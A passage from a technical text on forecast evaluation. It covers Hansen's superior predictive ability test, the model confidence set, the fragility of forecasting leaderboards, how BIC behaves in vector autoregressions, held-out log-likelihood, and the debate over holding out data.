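The forecaster needs only the stored losses, since White proves that the models don't have to be re-estimated on each artificial history. The proof concerns accuracy with the true coefficients, and White concedes that accuracy with estimated coefficients may be more relevant. Taking a maximum also doesn't solve the problem with nested models, which is that the variance of the loss differential vanishes.

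### Hansen's test of superior predictive ability

The reality check can miss a good model when the list also includes a very poor one. Suppose a good model beats the benchmark by 0.20 with a standard error of 0.07. Tested alone, it would have a one-sided p-value of 0.2 per cent. The list also includes an erratic model that is worse than the benchmark by 3.0, with a standard error of 0.5. Step 4 subtracts the erratic model's average, so its artificial gains are centred on zero and exceed 0.20 about 34 per cent of the time. The p-value of the whole test is therefore at least that high.

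Peter Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability makes two changes to the reality check. One is to divide each model's average gain by its standard error before taking the maximum. In the example this lowers the p-value to about 0.4 per cent, because the erratic model's large swings no longer count for more than the good model's small ones.

Dividing by the standard error doesn't help when there are many hopeless models. With 100 of them and independent errors, the good model's p-value would be nearly 20 per cent, because the artificial tables still treat each hopeless model as if it were as good as the benchmark. Hansen's test therefore drops that assumption for any model whose average gain is more than $\sqrt{2\log\log P}$ standard errors below zero, or 1.72 for $P = 80$ origins. Such a model keeps its poor average in the artificial tables and almost never supplies the maximum.

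Both tests require a benchmark, and rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that at least one model beats it. According to its *Module Reference*, the Python library arch includes both tests and a stepwise version that returns the models that beat the benchmark.

### The model confidence set

When there is no natural benchmark, the forecaster may want to know which of ten models might be the best. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose a procedure that returns a set of models instead of a single winner. They compare the set to a confidence interval because it contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The set is large if the data contain little information.

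The procedure starts with every model and repeats two steps:

1. Test whether all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
2. If the test rejects equality, drop the model that performs worst and return to step 1. Otherwise stop and report the models that remain.

One version uses the same statistic for the test and for the choice of the model to drop. For each remaining model it computes

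$$t_i = \frac{\bar L_i - \bar L}{\text{standard error of } (\bar L_i - \bar L)},$$

where $\bar L_i$ is the model's average loss and $\bar L$ is the average over all the remaining models. The test rejects equality if the largest $t_i$ is too large to be chance, and the model with that $t_i$ is the one to drop. The critical value comes from a bootstrap like White's.

Suppose five models have MSPEs of 0.92, 0.95, 0.99, 1.03 and 1.35 on a common scale, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The first round eliminates the worst model, which has a $t_i$ of 6.8. In the second round, the model at 1.03 has a $t_i$ of 1.3, well below the critical value of about 2.2, so the procedure stops with four models left. The fourth model's MSPE is 12 per cent above the winner's, but the data are not enough to rule it out.

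If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the same MSPEs are much more informative. The model at 1.03 now has a $t_i$ of 4.2 and drops out first, then the model at 0.99 drops out with a $t_i$ of 2.8. The last two models differ by too little to separate, so the set contains the models at 0.92 and 0.95.

In large samples, testing repeatedly doesn't make it easier to drop the best model by mistake. As long as an inferior model remains, the worst performer is almost certainly an inferior one. The mistake can therefore happen only once the remaining models are all equally good, and the test then wrongly rejects equality 5 per cent of the time.

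Barde notes that the model confidence set is more flexible than the other two tests because it needs no benchmark. But a model can survive because its losses vary too much for any test to reject it, so membership is not evidence of accuracy. The set also depends on the loss function, as Hansen and colleagues point out, and on which models the forecaster tried. Their published numbers may be hard to reproduce, because Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014) found that a programming error had made the original simulations and application use a different statistic, which does not fit the rule for dropping models.

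### Twenty series from one economy

Suppose a VAR beats separate autoregressions on 14 of 20 American economic series. If the series were independent and the methods equally good, the VAR would win on 14 or more about 6 per cent of the time. But the series are not independent. If the VAR happened to predict one recession well, it probably did better on output, employment, investment and several other series in the same few quarters.

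Suppose the loss differentials for any two series in the same quarter have a correlation of $\rho$. The average over $N$ series is then as precise as an average over

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent series. With a correlation of 0.3, twenty series are worth 3.0 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.3. More series from the same economy can never bring the number above $1/\rho$. A test that treats 20 series and 80 origins as 1,600 independent observations would understate the standard error by a factor of about 2.6.

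The remedy is to keep all the errors from one forecast origin together. A Diebold–Mariano test on the combined loss at each origin does this. A bootstrap can do it by resampling whole origins, each with the losses for every model, series and horizon. The artificial histories then include recessions that affect all the series at once, as real ones do.

When a comparison covers many unrelated datasets, the forecaster can resample the datasets instead. Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026) do this in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* to compare pretrained forecasting models, which learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. They wanted to know whether a standard transformer, a common type of neural network, could match more specialised designs. The GIFT-Eval benchmark scores models on 97 cases, each a combination of dataset, sampling frequency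 and horizon. Many cases differ only in horizon, so they share the same data.

The researchers grouped the cases into 55 clusters, one for each pair of dataset and frequency. Of these, 34 had one horizon and 21 had three. They sampled clusters at random with replacement, keeping each cluster's horizons together and sampling the two kinds of cluster separately so that the mix stayed the same. For each of 10,000 such samples, they computed the ratio of two models' average scores on the same cases. They took the middle 95 per cent of these ratios as an interval.

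| Standard transformer compared with | Ratio of scaled absolute errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 | 0.987 to 1.041 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 | 0.977 to 1.032 |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 | 0.982 to 1.062 |

All three intervals include 1, so the benchmark can't separate the standard transformer from the three strongest competitors. On a second benchmark, TIME, the method detected a difference of just 1.4 per cent between two versions of the paper's own model that differed only in training data. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.975 to 0.995. Similar models tend to do well and badly on the same cases, so a small gap between them is easier to detect.

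The intervals may still be somewhat too narrow, because a dataset recorded at two frequencies counts as two clusters and Wen and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons. Resampling datasets shows how the ranking might change on other datasets of the same kind, whereas resampling dates shows how it might change in another stretch of history. Someone with three series from one country has a single cluster and can only resample dates.

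### How fragile are published rankings?

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, varied one evaluation choice at a time while keeping the data and methods fixed. Their data are the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers on a marketplace for field technicians, where both authors work. They compared 24 methods and a simple reference, using forecasts up to six months ahead from eight origins. The company's method adjusts spending from the same month of the previous year for recent momentum.

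| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the company's method | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Errors in each Diebold–Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |

The evaluation of the total used fewer methods, more origins and a different error measure. When the researchers used the same 19 methods and eight origins for both evaluations, the company's method still came second on the total and seventeenth on the customers. As in the M5 competition, a good rank on totals didn't carry over to the individual series. The total is smooth enough for almost any method to forecast, while individual customers' spending is erratic.

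The number of errors in the test also affects whether a difference is significant. With 126 errors, no method was significantly better than the company's, and with 66,068 nearly all were. Customers share the same months, so the researchers averaged the differences over customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better, though a smaller advantage might not have remained significant.

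The choice of error measure could even reverse a significant result. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a lower average scaled error than the company's method (0.908 against 1.090), but it was significantly worse in the Diebold–Mariano test, which used unscaled absolute errors.

Some rankings in the study were stable, so the paper's title is a little too strong. Extending the horizon to twelve months barely changed the order of the models (rank correlation 0.98). In 2,000 random redraws of the customers, one of the same two neural networks always came first. Moving from totals to individual series had a similar effect on the M5 data but a weaker one on Australian tourism, where the individual series are already smooth.

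Islam and Mohammed also measured the value of choosing a method separately for each customer. The company averages the three methods that did best for that customer at earlier origins. Its average scaled error was 0.724, against 0.946 for always using the company's usual method and 0.540 for picking the best method at each origin with hindsight, so the rule closed about 55 per cent of the gap. But the hindsight figure partly reflects the selection effect, since the lowest of about 25 noisy scores is low partly by luck. The rule therefore probably captured more than 55 per cent of the achievable improvement.

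*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) criticises research on long-horizon forecasting with neural networks. Papers in this field usually compare models on a few standard datasets at horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and treat small reductions in average error as progress. Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask, "When a model reduces MSE by 0.003, what has truly improved?"

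Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiments, but it includes an illustrative table of three recent methods. At 96 steps on one dataset of electricity transformer readings, their squared errors are 0.311, 0.312 and 0.312. The first method has the lowest squared error at all four horizons on that dataset. The second has the lowest absolute error at all four, and on a companion dataset it has the lowest squared error at all four. Either method could be called the best, depending on the metric and dataset. The table has no standard errors, and a method's wins at four horizons on one dataset are far from independent.

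One proposal is to add measures of how well forecasts preserve trends and seasonal patterns, and of how useful they are for decisions. These measures could help people who use forecasts for those purposes. But each additional measure gives some model another chance to come first, so adding them would make the selection problem worse unless researchers choose the main measure beforehand.

Rankings can also change from week to week. In *LiveHouse-TS*, Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that collects forecasts of public data, such as river flow, air quality and the price of bitcoin, before the outcomes exist. They compared eight pretrained models and four classical ones and reported results for the 10 of their 17 datasets that arrived without gaps. They ranked the models by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures the accuracy of a whole predicted distribution.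 Over four consecutive weeks, the lead changed among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS.

The paper concludes that no model dominates all the time. But the weekly changes are weak evidence that the models' relative quality changed. If four models were equally good and each week's scores were independent, the same model would lead in all four weeks only one time in 64. The leaders are close in an overall ranking of the same benchmark, where Chronos-2 won 67.1 per cent of its pairwise comparisons and TiRex won 66.8 per cent.

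LiveHouse-TS also reports a larger reversal. Chronos-2 ranks first on three historical benchmarks but near the bottom of the pretrained models by CRPS on a month of live data, where Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 lead. The detailed scores make this hard to accept. On the price of bitcoin, Chronos-2's root mean squared error was less than half of Toto's and their percentage errors were almost equal, yet Chronos-2's CRPS was 11 times Toto's. Very poor probability forecasts could explain that, but it seems more likely that the scores were computed on different scales or dates. In a later ranking that uses only forecasts both models made, Chronos-2 leads on CRPS as well.

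Scaling mistakes of this kind are easy to make. In their first analysis, Islam and Mohammed divided the errors of the company's combined forecasts by a smaller number than they used for the individual methods. This made the combination look much worse than the company's usual method, when it was 23.5 per cent better.

### Working rules

The forecaster should name one primary measure and one primary horizon before seeing any errors. Three series, eight horizons and two error measures allow 48 separate rankings, and some model that is no better than the rest will probably lead a few of them. The other rankings are worth reporting as secondary results. *Learning to forecast* (Bracher, Koster and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a university course in which students forecast a stock index, temperature and wind speed every week. The organisers published their rules and primary score before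 the first forecast. They also disclosed that they had dropped a planned third way of combining the students' forecasts.

The forecaster should count every lag length, estimation window, transformation and abandoned model tried, and store all their losses, because the reality check requires a column for each. White points out that accounting for other researchers' searches would require their losses too. These are rarely available, so a p-value based only on one's own models is usually too low when many people have studied the same data.

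Neural networks start training from random values, so two runs of the same design can give different forecasts. The forecaster should train each design several times and report the average error and its spread. Reporting only the best run is another form of selection. If the MSPE has a standard deviation of 3 per cent across runs, the best of five runs will look about 3.5 per cent better than a typical one. A forecaster who plans to average the forecasts of several runs should score that average as the candidate.

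Repeated runs matter most when the leading models have similar errors. The two neural networks at the top of the marketplace ranking had average scaled errors of 0.806 and 0.809. Neither used a fixed random seed, and one network's score changed in the third decimal place between two complete runs. Repeating runs of large models can take a lot of computing time. Each pretraining run in the transformer study took 1,248 hours of GPU time, and the researchers trained each version once, so their intervals don't include variation between runs.

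When the data don't show which of the leading models is best, the report should list them as tied, for example by giving the model confidence set instead of a ranking. The forecaster can then choose among them on other grounds. In the transformer study, Wen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing the input series into segments. The average CRPS was 0.487 for both, and each did better on about half of the 97 cases. They kept the longer segments because the shorter ones doubled the model's input.

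## What does BIC measure in a multivariate model?

When models tie on held-out error, forecasters often turn to BIC. It uses all 200 quarters without a sample split and requires estimating each model only once. But BIC does not estimate forecast error, and in a model of several series it depends on quantities that do not enter the MSPE.

### The probability of all the data

BIC comes from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to models as well as to outcomes. If two models seem equally likely before the data arrive, the odds between them afterwards equal the ratio of the probabilities they gave to those data. This ratio is the Bayes factor. A model with unknown parameters $\theta$ gives the data a different probability for each value of $\theta$, so the calculation averages over the values. The weights are the prior distribution $\pi(\theta)$, which describes how plausible each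 value was beforehand:

$$p(y \mid M) = \int p(y \mid \theta, M)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The marginal likelihood is the average of a model's likelihood over the prior distribution of its parameters. A larger model includes parameter values that fit better, but also many more that fit badly and lower the average.

The integral is often hard to compute, and BIC approximates it in large samples. With many observations the likelihood has a narrow peak at its maximum, and nearly all of the integral comes from the area around that peak. There the log-likelihood is close to a quadratic, so the peak has the shape of a normal density. Its width in each direction is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, as standard errors are. With $d$ parameters, its volume is therefore its height $\hat L$ times something proportional to $T^{-d/2}$. Taking logs and multiplying by −2 gives

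$$-2\log p(y \mid M) \approx -2\log \hat L + d\log T + c,$$

where $c$ collects the terms that don't grow with $T$, including the prior's density at the peak. Dropping $c$ leaves BIC. Schwarz (1978), in *Estimating the Dimension of a Model*, derived the criterion this way and noted that the remaining terms don't depend on the prior, so the criterion is also valid outside Bayesian statistics.

Schwarz assumed independent observations, which quarterly series are not. *Generalizing the Derivation of the Schwarz Information Criterion* (Cavanaugh and Neath, 1999) removed that assumption. The new derivation mainly requires that the log-likelihood per observation be smooth, converge as the sample grows, and have a single peak from which it falls in every direction. The paper's example is the state-space model, a class that includes VARs. A VARMA whose autoregressive and moving-average terms cancel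 out doesn't meet these conditions, because its likelihood is flat in some directions.

The dropped term $c$ can matter. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, note that BIC does not give the correct Bayes factor even in very large samples, though it gives a reasonable indication of the evidence. BIC is more accurate if the prior contains about as much information as one observation. For a coefficient with a standard error of 0.07, or $1/\sqrt{200}$, such a prior has a standard deviation of 1. Most economists would expect a coefficient on last year's value of another series to be much closer to zero. With a prior standard deviation of 0.2, the exact penalty for the coefficient is $\log(1 + 200 \times 0.04)$, or 2.2, compared with 5.3 under BIC and 2 under AIC. BIC is strict partly because it implies a vaguer prior than many forecasters hold.

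Kass and Raftery also give a rough rule for when the approximation behind BIC is reliable. They worry about samples with fewer than 5 observations per parameter and are comfortable with more than 20. The VAR(4) has 45 parameters (39 coefficients and 6 distinct covariance entries), so 200 quarters give about 4.4 per parameter. But the rule wasn't written for systems of equations, and each equation has about 15 quarters for each of its 13 coefficients.

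### The penalty for extra coefficients

The manual for Stata's *varsoc*, a command for choosing lag lengths, gives the maximised log-likelihood of a VAR with normal shocks as

$$\log\hat L = -\frac{T}{2}\left(\log|\hat\Sigma| + k\log 2\pi + k\right),$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the residuals, computed by dividing by $T$. Dividing BIC and AIC by $T$ and dropping whatever is the same for every VAR leaves

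$$\frac{\text{BIC}}{T} = \log|\hat\Sigma| + \frac{\log T}{T}\,k(kp+1), \qquad \frac{\text{AIC}}{T} = \log|\hat\Sigma| + \frac{2}{T}\,k(kp+1).$$

In the three-series case, going from a VAR(1) to a VAR(4) adds 27 coefficients and raises the BIC penalty by 27 × 5.298/200 = 0.715. BIC therefore favors the VAR(4) only if the log-determinant falls by more than 0.715. If the correlations between residuals don't change and the fall is split equally across the series, the log of each residual variance must fall by more than 0.238. Each variance must then drop below $e^{-0.238}$, or 0.79, of its VAR(1) value, a reduction of about 21%.

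| Change of model | Extra coefficients | BIC penalty | Fall needed in each residual variance | AIC penalty | Fall needed under AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AR(1)s to VAR(1) | 6 | 0.159 | 5% | 0.060 | 2% |
| VAR(1) to VAR(4) | 27 | 0.715 | 21% | 0.270 | 9% |

If the extra lags help predict only one of the three series, that series' residual variance must fall by 51 per cent for the lags to improve the model's BIC, and by 24 per cent for them to improve its AIC.

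For a single regression, Diebold gives an equivalent form in which BIC ranks models by the mean squared residual times $T^{d/T}$, and AIC by the mean squared residual times $e^{2d/T}$. For 13 coefficients and 200 quarters, the AIC factor is 1.14. That is also the ratio of a correct VAR(4)'s expected one-step MSPE to its expected mean squared residual, 1.065 to 0.935. Multiplying by the AIC factor therefore turns the mean squared residual into an estimate of one-step MSPE, at least when the model is correct. The BIC factor is 1.41, so BIC does not estimate MSPE. Once we allow for the fall in residuals that even useless lags produce, the VAR(4) has the lower BIC only if its extra lags truly reduce the one-step error variance by about 17 per cent. A reduction of about 4 per cent is enough for it to forecast better one quarter ahead.

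The Stata manual applies both criteria to 71 quarters of West German investment, income and consumption data. The table shows each criterion relative to a model with no lags, in which every series grows at a constant average rate plus noise.

| Lags | Log-likelihood | AIC against no lags | BIC against no lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 564.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 576.4 | −5.3 | +15.1 |
| 2 | 588.9 | −12.2 | +28.6 |
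| 3 | 591.2 | +1.1 | +62.2 |
| 4 | 598.5 | +4.7 | +86.1 |

AIC favours two lags and BIC favours none. With 71 quarters, each coefficient costs 4.3 under BIC, and every lag adds nine of them.

The problem grows with the number of series. In a ten-series VAR with 200 quarters, one more lag adds 100 coefficients, and every residual variance has to fall by 23 per cent for BIC to favour the extra lag. With three series the figure is 8 per cent. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) reports that BIC needs large samples to find the right number of lags in larger systems. It proposes a criterion based on squared error, which stops falling once the model has enough lags. In the paper's simulations, this criterion did better than AIC and BIC when the models were misspecified.

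### Which BIC values are comparable?

The models must be fitted to the same quarters. With 204 quarters of data, a VAR(1) can use 203 and a VAR(4) only 200. Each of the three extra quarters adds about $8.5 + \log|\hat\Sigma|$ to the VAR(1)'s BIC. If the shock variances are all 1, the VAR(1)'s BIC is about 26 too high, and if they are all 0.01, it is about 16 too low. Using different samples can therefore favour either model, depending on the units. Stata avoids this by fitting every lag length to the sample that the longest one allows. *A Note on the Selection of Time Series Models* (Ng and Perron, 2005) reports simulations in which the lag lengths chosen by AIC and BIC are sensitive both to this choice of sample and to whether the residual variance is adjusted for degrees of freedom. For the VAR(4) against the VAR(1), that adjustment would raise the effective penalty from 0.715 to 0.856.

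The models must also describe the same variable. Comparing a model of the log of a series with a model of the series itself requires adding $2\sum\log y_t$ to the log model's BIC, which converts its density to the original scale. For an index near 100 over 200 quarters, this correction is about 1,840, so without it the log model would wrongly appear far better. R-bloggers' *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* warns against comparing a model of changes with a model of levels, because differencing loses observations. However, given the previous value, a density for the change is also a density for the level, so the two are comparable if the forecaster scores both on the same quarters.

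Programs can differ in which constants they include in an information criterion. *AIC calculations* (2023) fits one regression to 100 observations with two R functions and gets AICs of 275.6 and −8.2, because only one keeps the constant $n(1 + \log 2\pi)$. In the three-series case the corresponding constant is about 1,700. Some programs also use an approximate likelihood. For such reasons, OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* advises against comparing ARIMA and exponential smoothing models by information criteria and uses cross-validation instead.

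BIC's parameter count must include every estimated parameter. Counting the six entries of the shock covariance matrix doesn't affect the comparison when every model estimates all six, but it does when one model sets some of them to zero.

### Models without a usable count or likelihood

A VAR with shrinkage has 39 coefficients, but counting all of them overstates its flexibility because they can't fit the data as freely as least-squares coefficients can. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding et al., 2020) uses a standard measure of effective degrees of freedom, the trace of the matrix that turns the outcomes into fitted values. If shrinkage halves every fitted value, 13 coefficients count as 6.5. Putting that number into BIC is only a rough fix, because BIC also assumes that the coefficients maximise the likelihood, and the shrunken ones don't. For many Bayesian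 VARs, the forecaster can instead use the marginal likelihood, which has an exact formula.

The separate regressions behind direct multi-step forecasts don't together define one probability model of the data. Even for a single horizon, the usual likelihood treats overlapping eight-quarter errors as independent. It therefore tends to overstate how much a useless lag improves the fit, which makes the BIC penalty too small.

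For a neural network with 10,000 weights, the BIC penalty would be about 53,000, and no improvement in fit on 600 data points could plausibly offset it. The network's likelihood has many peaks and flat stretches, so the derivation of BIC doesn't apply. Training is also often stopped on purpose before the likelihood reaches its maximum.

A pretrained model may estimate no parameters from the 200 quarters. Counting all its weights makes the BIC penalty far too large, and counting zero parameters removes it. Zero would be defensible if the model had not been trained on any of the evaluation data, but that is often hard to establish. Many such models also produce a few quantiles instead of a full density, so computing their likelihood requires further assumptions.

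### What BIC leaves out

BIC scores the joint density of next quarter's values, which includes their variances and correlations. Suppose a forecaster fits three separate AR(1)s and treats their shocks as unrelated, although the residuals of two of them have a correlation of 0.6. Adding the three covariances to the model, with the same least-squares coefficients, lowers BIC by 200 × 0.446 − 3 × 5.3, or about 73. Every point forecast and every MSPE stays the same. (Maximum likelihood would re-estimate the coefficients jointly and lower BIC slightly further.)

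BIC can also favor extra parameters that capture the shape of the distribution. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) fitted mixtures of normal distributions to data generated from two skewed groups. BIC selected many more than two components because the extra ones helped reproduce the skewness.

The opposite can happen at long horizons, where BIC may reject a parameter that matters. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.95, and we compare that model, with its constant, to a random walk with no estimated coefficients. One quarter ahead, the random walk's MSPE is only 2.6 per cent higher. Over 200 quarters, that difference favours the AR(1) by about 5 points of BIC, and estimating its two coefficients improves the fit by about 2 more. The penalty for those coefficients is 10.6, so BIC will usually favour the random walk. Yet eight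 quarters ahead, the random walk's MSPE is 20 per cent higher than that of the AR(1) with the true coefficients. Estimation error would remove some of the AR(1)'s advantage, but BIC doesn't measure accuracy at that horizon.

### The held-out log-likelihood

A measure between BIC and the MSPE is the held-out log-likelihood. At each origin the forecaster records the density $\hat p_t$ that the model's forecast gave to the outcome, then adds up the logs:

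$$\text{LL}(h) = \sum_{t=R}^{T-h}\log \hat p_t(y_{t+h}).$$

A higher score is better. Like the MSPE, the score uses only later data and works at any horizon, and like BIC, it evaluates the whole distribution. *Model Selection Criteria Using Likelihood Functions and Out-of-Sample Performance* notes that rankings by forecast error use only information about the expected value, although models usually describe the entire distribution.

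For a normal forecast with covariance matrix $S_t$ and error vector $e$,

$$-2\log\hat p_t = k\log 2\pi + \log|S_t| + e'S_t^{-1}e .$$

The last term measures the errors relative to the model's forecast uncertainty, and the log-determinant penalises needlessly uncertain forecasts. Suppose two models of one series make identical point forecasts with an MSPE of 4, but one forecasts a variance of 1 and the other a variance of 4. Leaving out the constant, their average scores on this scale, where lower is better, are 4.0 and 2.4, even though their MSPEs are equal.

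Kass and Raftery show that the log marginal likelihood is exactly the sum of the logs of the one-step forecast densities, starting from the first observation, where the forecast relies on the prior alone. BIC approximates −2 times the log marginal likelihood, so it approximates a held-out score that begins at quarter 1. This also explains the size of its penalty. At origin $t$, estimating $d$ coefficients worsens the score by about $d/t$ on the −2 log scale, which adds up to about $d \log T$ over $T$ quarters.

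Starting the evaluation at quarter 120 leaves out the early quarters, when estimation error was largest. The penalty for the VAR(4)'s 27 extra coefficients is then about 27 × log(200/120), or 14 points over 80 quarters, which is 0.17 a quarter. In BIC the penalty is 0.715 a quarter, or 0.58 after allowing for the improvement in fit that useless coefficients bring. The VAR(4) can therefore have a better held-out log-likelihood and a worse BIC on the same data, because BIC also counts the errors it would have made when estimated on only 30 or 50 quarters.

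The forecaster can compute the held-out log-likelihood for a shrunken VAR, a direct regression or any other model that produces a density, without counting parameters. The Diebold–Mariano test applies to differences in log scores as well as in squared errors. However, the measure requires a good forecast of the covariance matrix at each horizon, and one surprising quarter can dominate it. An outcome six standard deviations from a normal forecast adds 38 to minus twice the log-likelihood, compared with 15 under a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom and the same scale.

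### How large is a difference in BIC?

Because BIC approximates −2 times a log probability, a difference of $\Delta$ between two models corresponds to odds of about $e^{\Delta/2}$ to 1, if they were equally likely beforehand. Kass and Raftery suggest this scale:

| Difference in BIC | Approximate odds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | up to 3 to 1 | barely worth mentioning |
| 2 to 6 | 3 to 20 to 1 | positive |
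| 6 to 10 | 20 to 150 to 1 | strong |
| over 10 | over 150 to 1 | very strong |

In the American consumption and income example, the BIC difference of 14 in favour of one lag means odds of about 1,100 to 1. For the West German series, the difference of 28.6 in favour of no lags over two means odds of about 1.6 million to 1, although AIC favours two lags. The odds become this large because BIC adds up evidence over every quarter. If two models of three series have the same number of parameters, but one has residual variances 1.7 per cent lower in each series, their BICs differ by 10 over 200 quarters.

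The odds are meaningful as probabilities only if one of the models is true, which Diebold notes is an implicit assumption of the Bayesian comparison. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives a 20 per cent chance of heads and another gives 80 per cent. The models are equally wrong, yet 52 heads in 100 tosses favour the second by 256 to 1. The odds exceed 150 to 1 for one model or the other in about 76 per cent of samples of 100 tosses, and in about 98 per cent of samples of 10,000. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses the same two models to show how a Bayesian can become strongly convinced that one of two equally bad models is better.

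Oelrich and colleagues found this overconfidence in the Smets and Wouters DSGE model, which describes seven economic series. The original study compared a base version with eight variants, and one variant received a probability of 99 per cent. Oelrich and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on 1,000 bootstrap samples. In 35 per cent of the samples, one model received more than 99 per cent, and five different models did so across those samples. They point out that Smets and Wouters went on to use the base version.

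They also derive the sampling variance of the log Bayes factor for two linear regressions. This variance is larger when the models' best approximations to the truth differ more, when the models have more flexibility that they don't share, and when they understate the variability of the data. For example, if two equally good regressions have best fits that typically differ by 0.3 of a shock's standard deviation, then over 200 quarters the difference on the BIC scale has a standard deviation of about 8.5 from this source alone. It therefore exceeds 10 in either direction about a quarter of the time. This should be less of a problem when comparing nested VARs, which share much of their flexibility, than when comparing a VAR with a DSGE model.

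Collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model, as Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*. But if one candidate is closer to the truth than the rest, Bayesian comparison will eventually select it, so *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) seems slightly too pessimistic in saying that it is unclear what the model chosen by BIC can achieve when no candidate is true. Closeness here is the average gap between the log densities of the true process and the model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is measured on one-quarter-ahead densities, so the closest model need not have the lowest MSPE at eight quarters. Jewson notes that the divergence also depends heavily on the tails of the distribution, so a few extreme quarters can determine which model is chosen.

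## Which picks the better forecaster, held-out error or BIC?

Diebold argues that methods that use the full sample, such as BIC, are simpler and better than held-out error for choosing between models that the forecaster can estimate. He and Mariano designed the standard test for held-out comparisons, but they intended it for comparing forecasts, not models. He thinks it is mostly a mistake to treat held-out error as the real test of a model and BIC as a rough substitute, as many forecasters do.

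### The case for using all the data

For two nested linear regressions with normal shocks, Diebold notes that no test is more powerful than the classical F-test, which compares their residuals over the whole sample. Bayesian comparison also uses all the observed data. In large samples, the three standard tests of whether coefficients are zero (likelihood-ratio, Wald and Lagrange multiplier) have the greatest possible power against small departures from zero, and all three use every observation. When there are many candidate models, AIC and BIC guard against overfitting by inflating the full-sample residuals instead of setting data aside.

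He also considers the best case for held-out error, predictive least squares. This rolling-origin procedure re-estimates each model on an expanding window, forecasts one step ahead, and picks the model with the lowest MSPE. In large samples it can find the true model if that model is among the candidates. BIC can do the same with less work, and he expects it to do better in small samples because it uses all the data. Held-out comparisons also let a researcher search over split points for a favorable result.

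He thinks held-out errors are useful only for studying a model's past performance. A forecaster who has chosen a model on the full sample can use them to see when and why it did well. He cites a study that found stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Even this analysis requires the data as they stood at the time, which few such studies use.

Part of this argument is weaker than it seems, because the F-test is the best way to test whether extra coefficients are zero, but a forecaster needs to know whether they are large enough that including them reduces forecast error despite the error in estimating them. A single extra coefficient is large enough if its true value is more than one standard error from zero. The Bayesian example is also less of a contrast than it seems, because the log marginal likelihood is itself a held-out score that starts at quarter 1.

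### Modellers who search

A practical reason to hold out data is that the person choosing the model often can't trust the person who built it. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* (Schorfheide and Wolpin, 2013) formalizes this argument. A Bayesian who specifies every model honestly wastes information by holding data back. But when modellers can search the data and adjust their models to fit, a policymaker may do better by keeping some of the data from them.

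Hansen and Timmermann, replying to Diebold, measured how many more models a researcher must search to produce a false success on held-out data than on the data used to fit the models. They simulated 50 observations of pure noise and a pool of useless predictors, then fitted every regression with four predictors from the pool. They counted a model as a success if it cut the sum of squared errors by at least 9.49 times the noise variance. A single useless model does this 5 per cent of the time on the fitting data. On new data, the chance of finding a success reached 5 per cent with a pool of 20 predictors, which allows 4,845 models. With a pool of 25, the chance of finding one on the fitting data was above 70 per cent.

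BIC would have been stricter than this 5 per cent test. With four extra coefficients and 50 observations, the improvement in fit has to exceed 4 × log 50, or 15.6. A single useless model does that only about 0.4 per cent of the time. But the best of several thousand models does it far more often, and BIC does not adjust for the number of models tried.

The protection depends on comparing raw errors, which include all the error that comes from estimating the larger model's parameters. Clark and West's adjustment removes that effect, and Hansen and Timmermann concede that their argument is then weaker. The protection also requires that the modellers have no access to the held-out data.

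### Why luck in the sample reverses

The reason false successes are rarer on new data is that the same luck has opposite effects on the two samples. Hansen proves that the gain in the estimation sample and the loss on new data, which are equal on average, are also linked case by case. Let $\eta$ be the gain in twice the log-likelihood from using the estimated coefficients instead of the true ones, and $\tilde\eta$ the same quantity on a new sample of equal length. If the model is correct, then in large samples

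$$\tilde\eta \mid \eta \;\sim\; N(-\eta,\; 4\eta).$$

The theorem assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and that the forecaster estimates the coefficients once, on the first sample. It extends to other smooth loss functions. If the new sample is 40 per cent as long, the expected loss is 40 per cent as large.

Suppose adding two useless lags improves the fit over 200 quarters by 12 points, which is enough for the larger model to have the better BIC. Over the next 200 quarters, its fit is expected to be 12 points worse, with a standard deviation of about 7. This raises the expected mean squared error by about 6 per cent of the shock variance. Two useless lags raise it by only 1 per cent on average, so those that pass BIC are unusually harmful. Hansen therefore regards a larger model's win on new data as stronger evidence than a better fit to the data used to estimate it.

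With one extra model, BIC favors useless lags in only about one in 200 samples, but the risk of picking a useless model grows with the number of candidates. In one of Hansen's examples, the outcome is pure noise, and each of $K$ regressions uses one useless predictor and 100 observations. The forecaster picks the model with the best AIC, written here as a sum of squared errors with a correction for the estimated coefficient. A forecast with no predictor would score 100.

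| Models tried | Winner's corrected score | Winner's actual score on 100 new observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101.0 | 101.0 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 102.8 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 103.8 |
| 20 | 97.2 | 104.9 |

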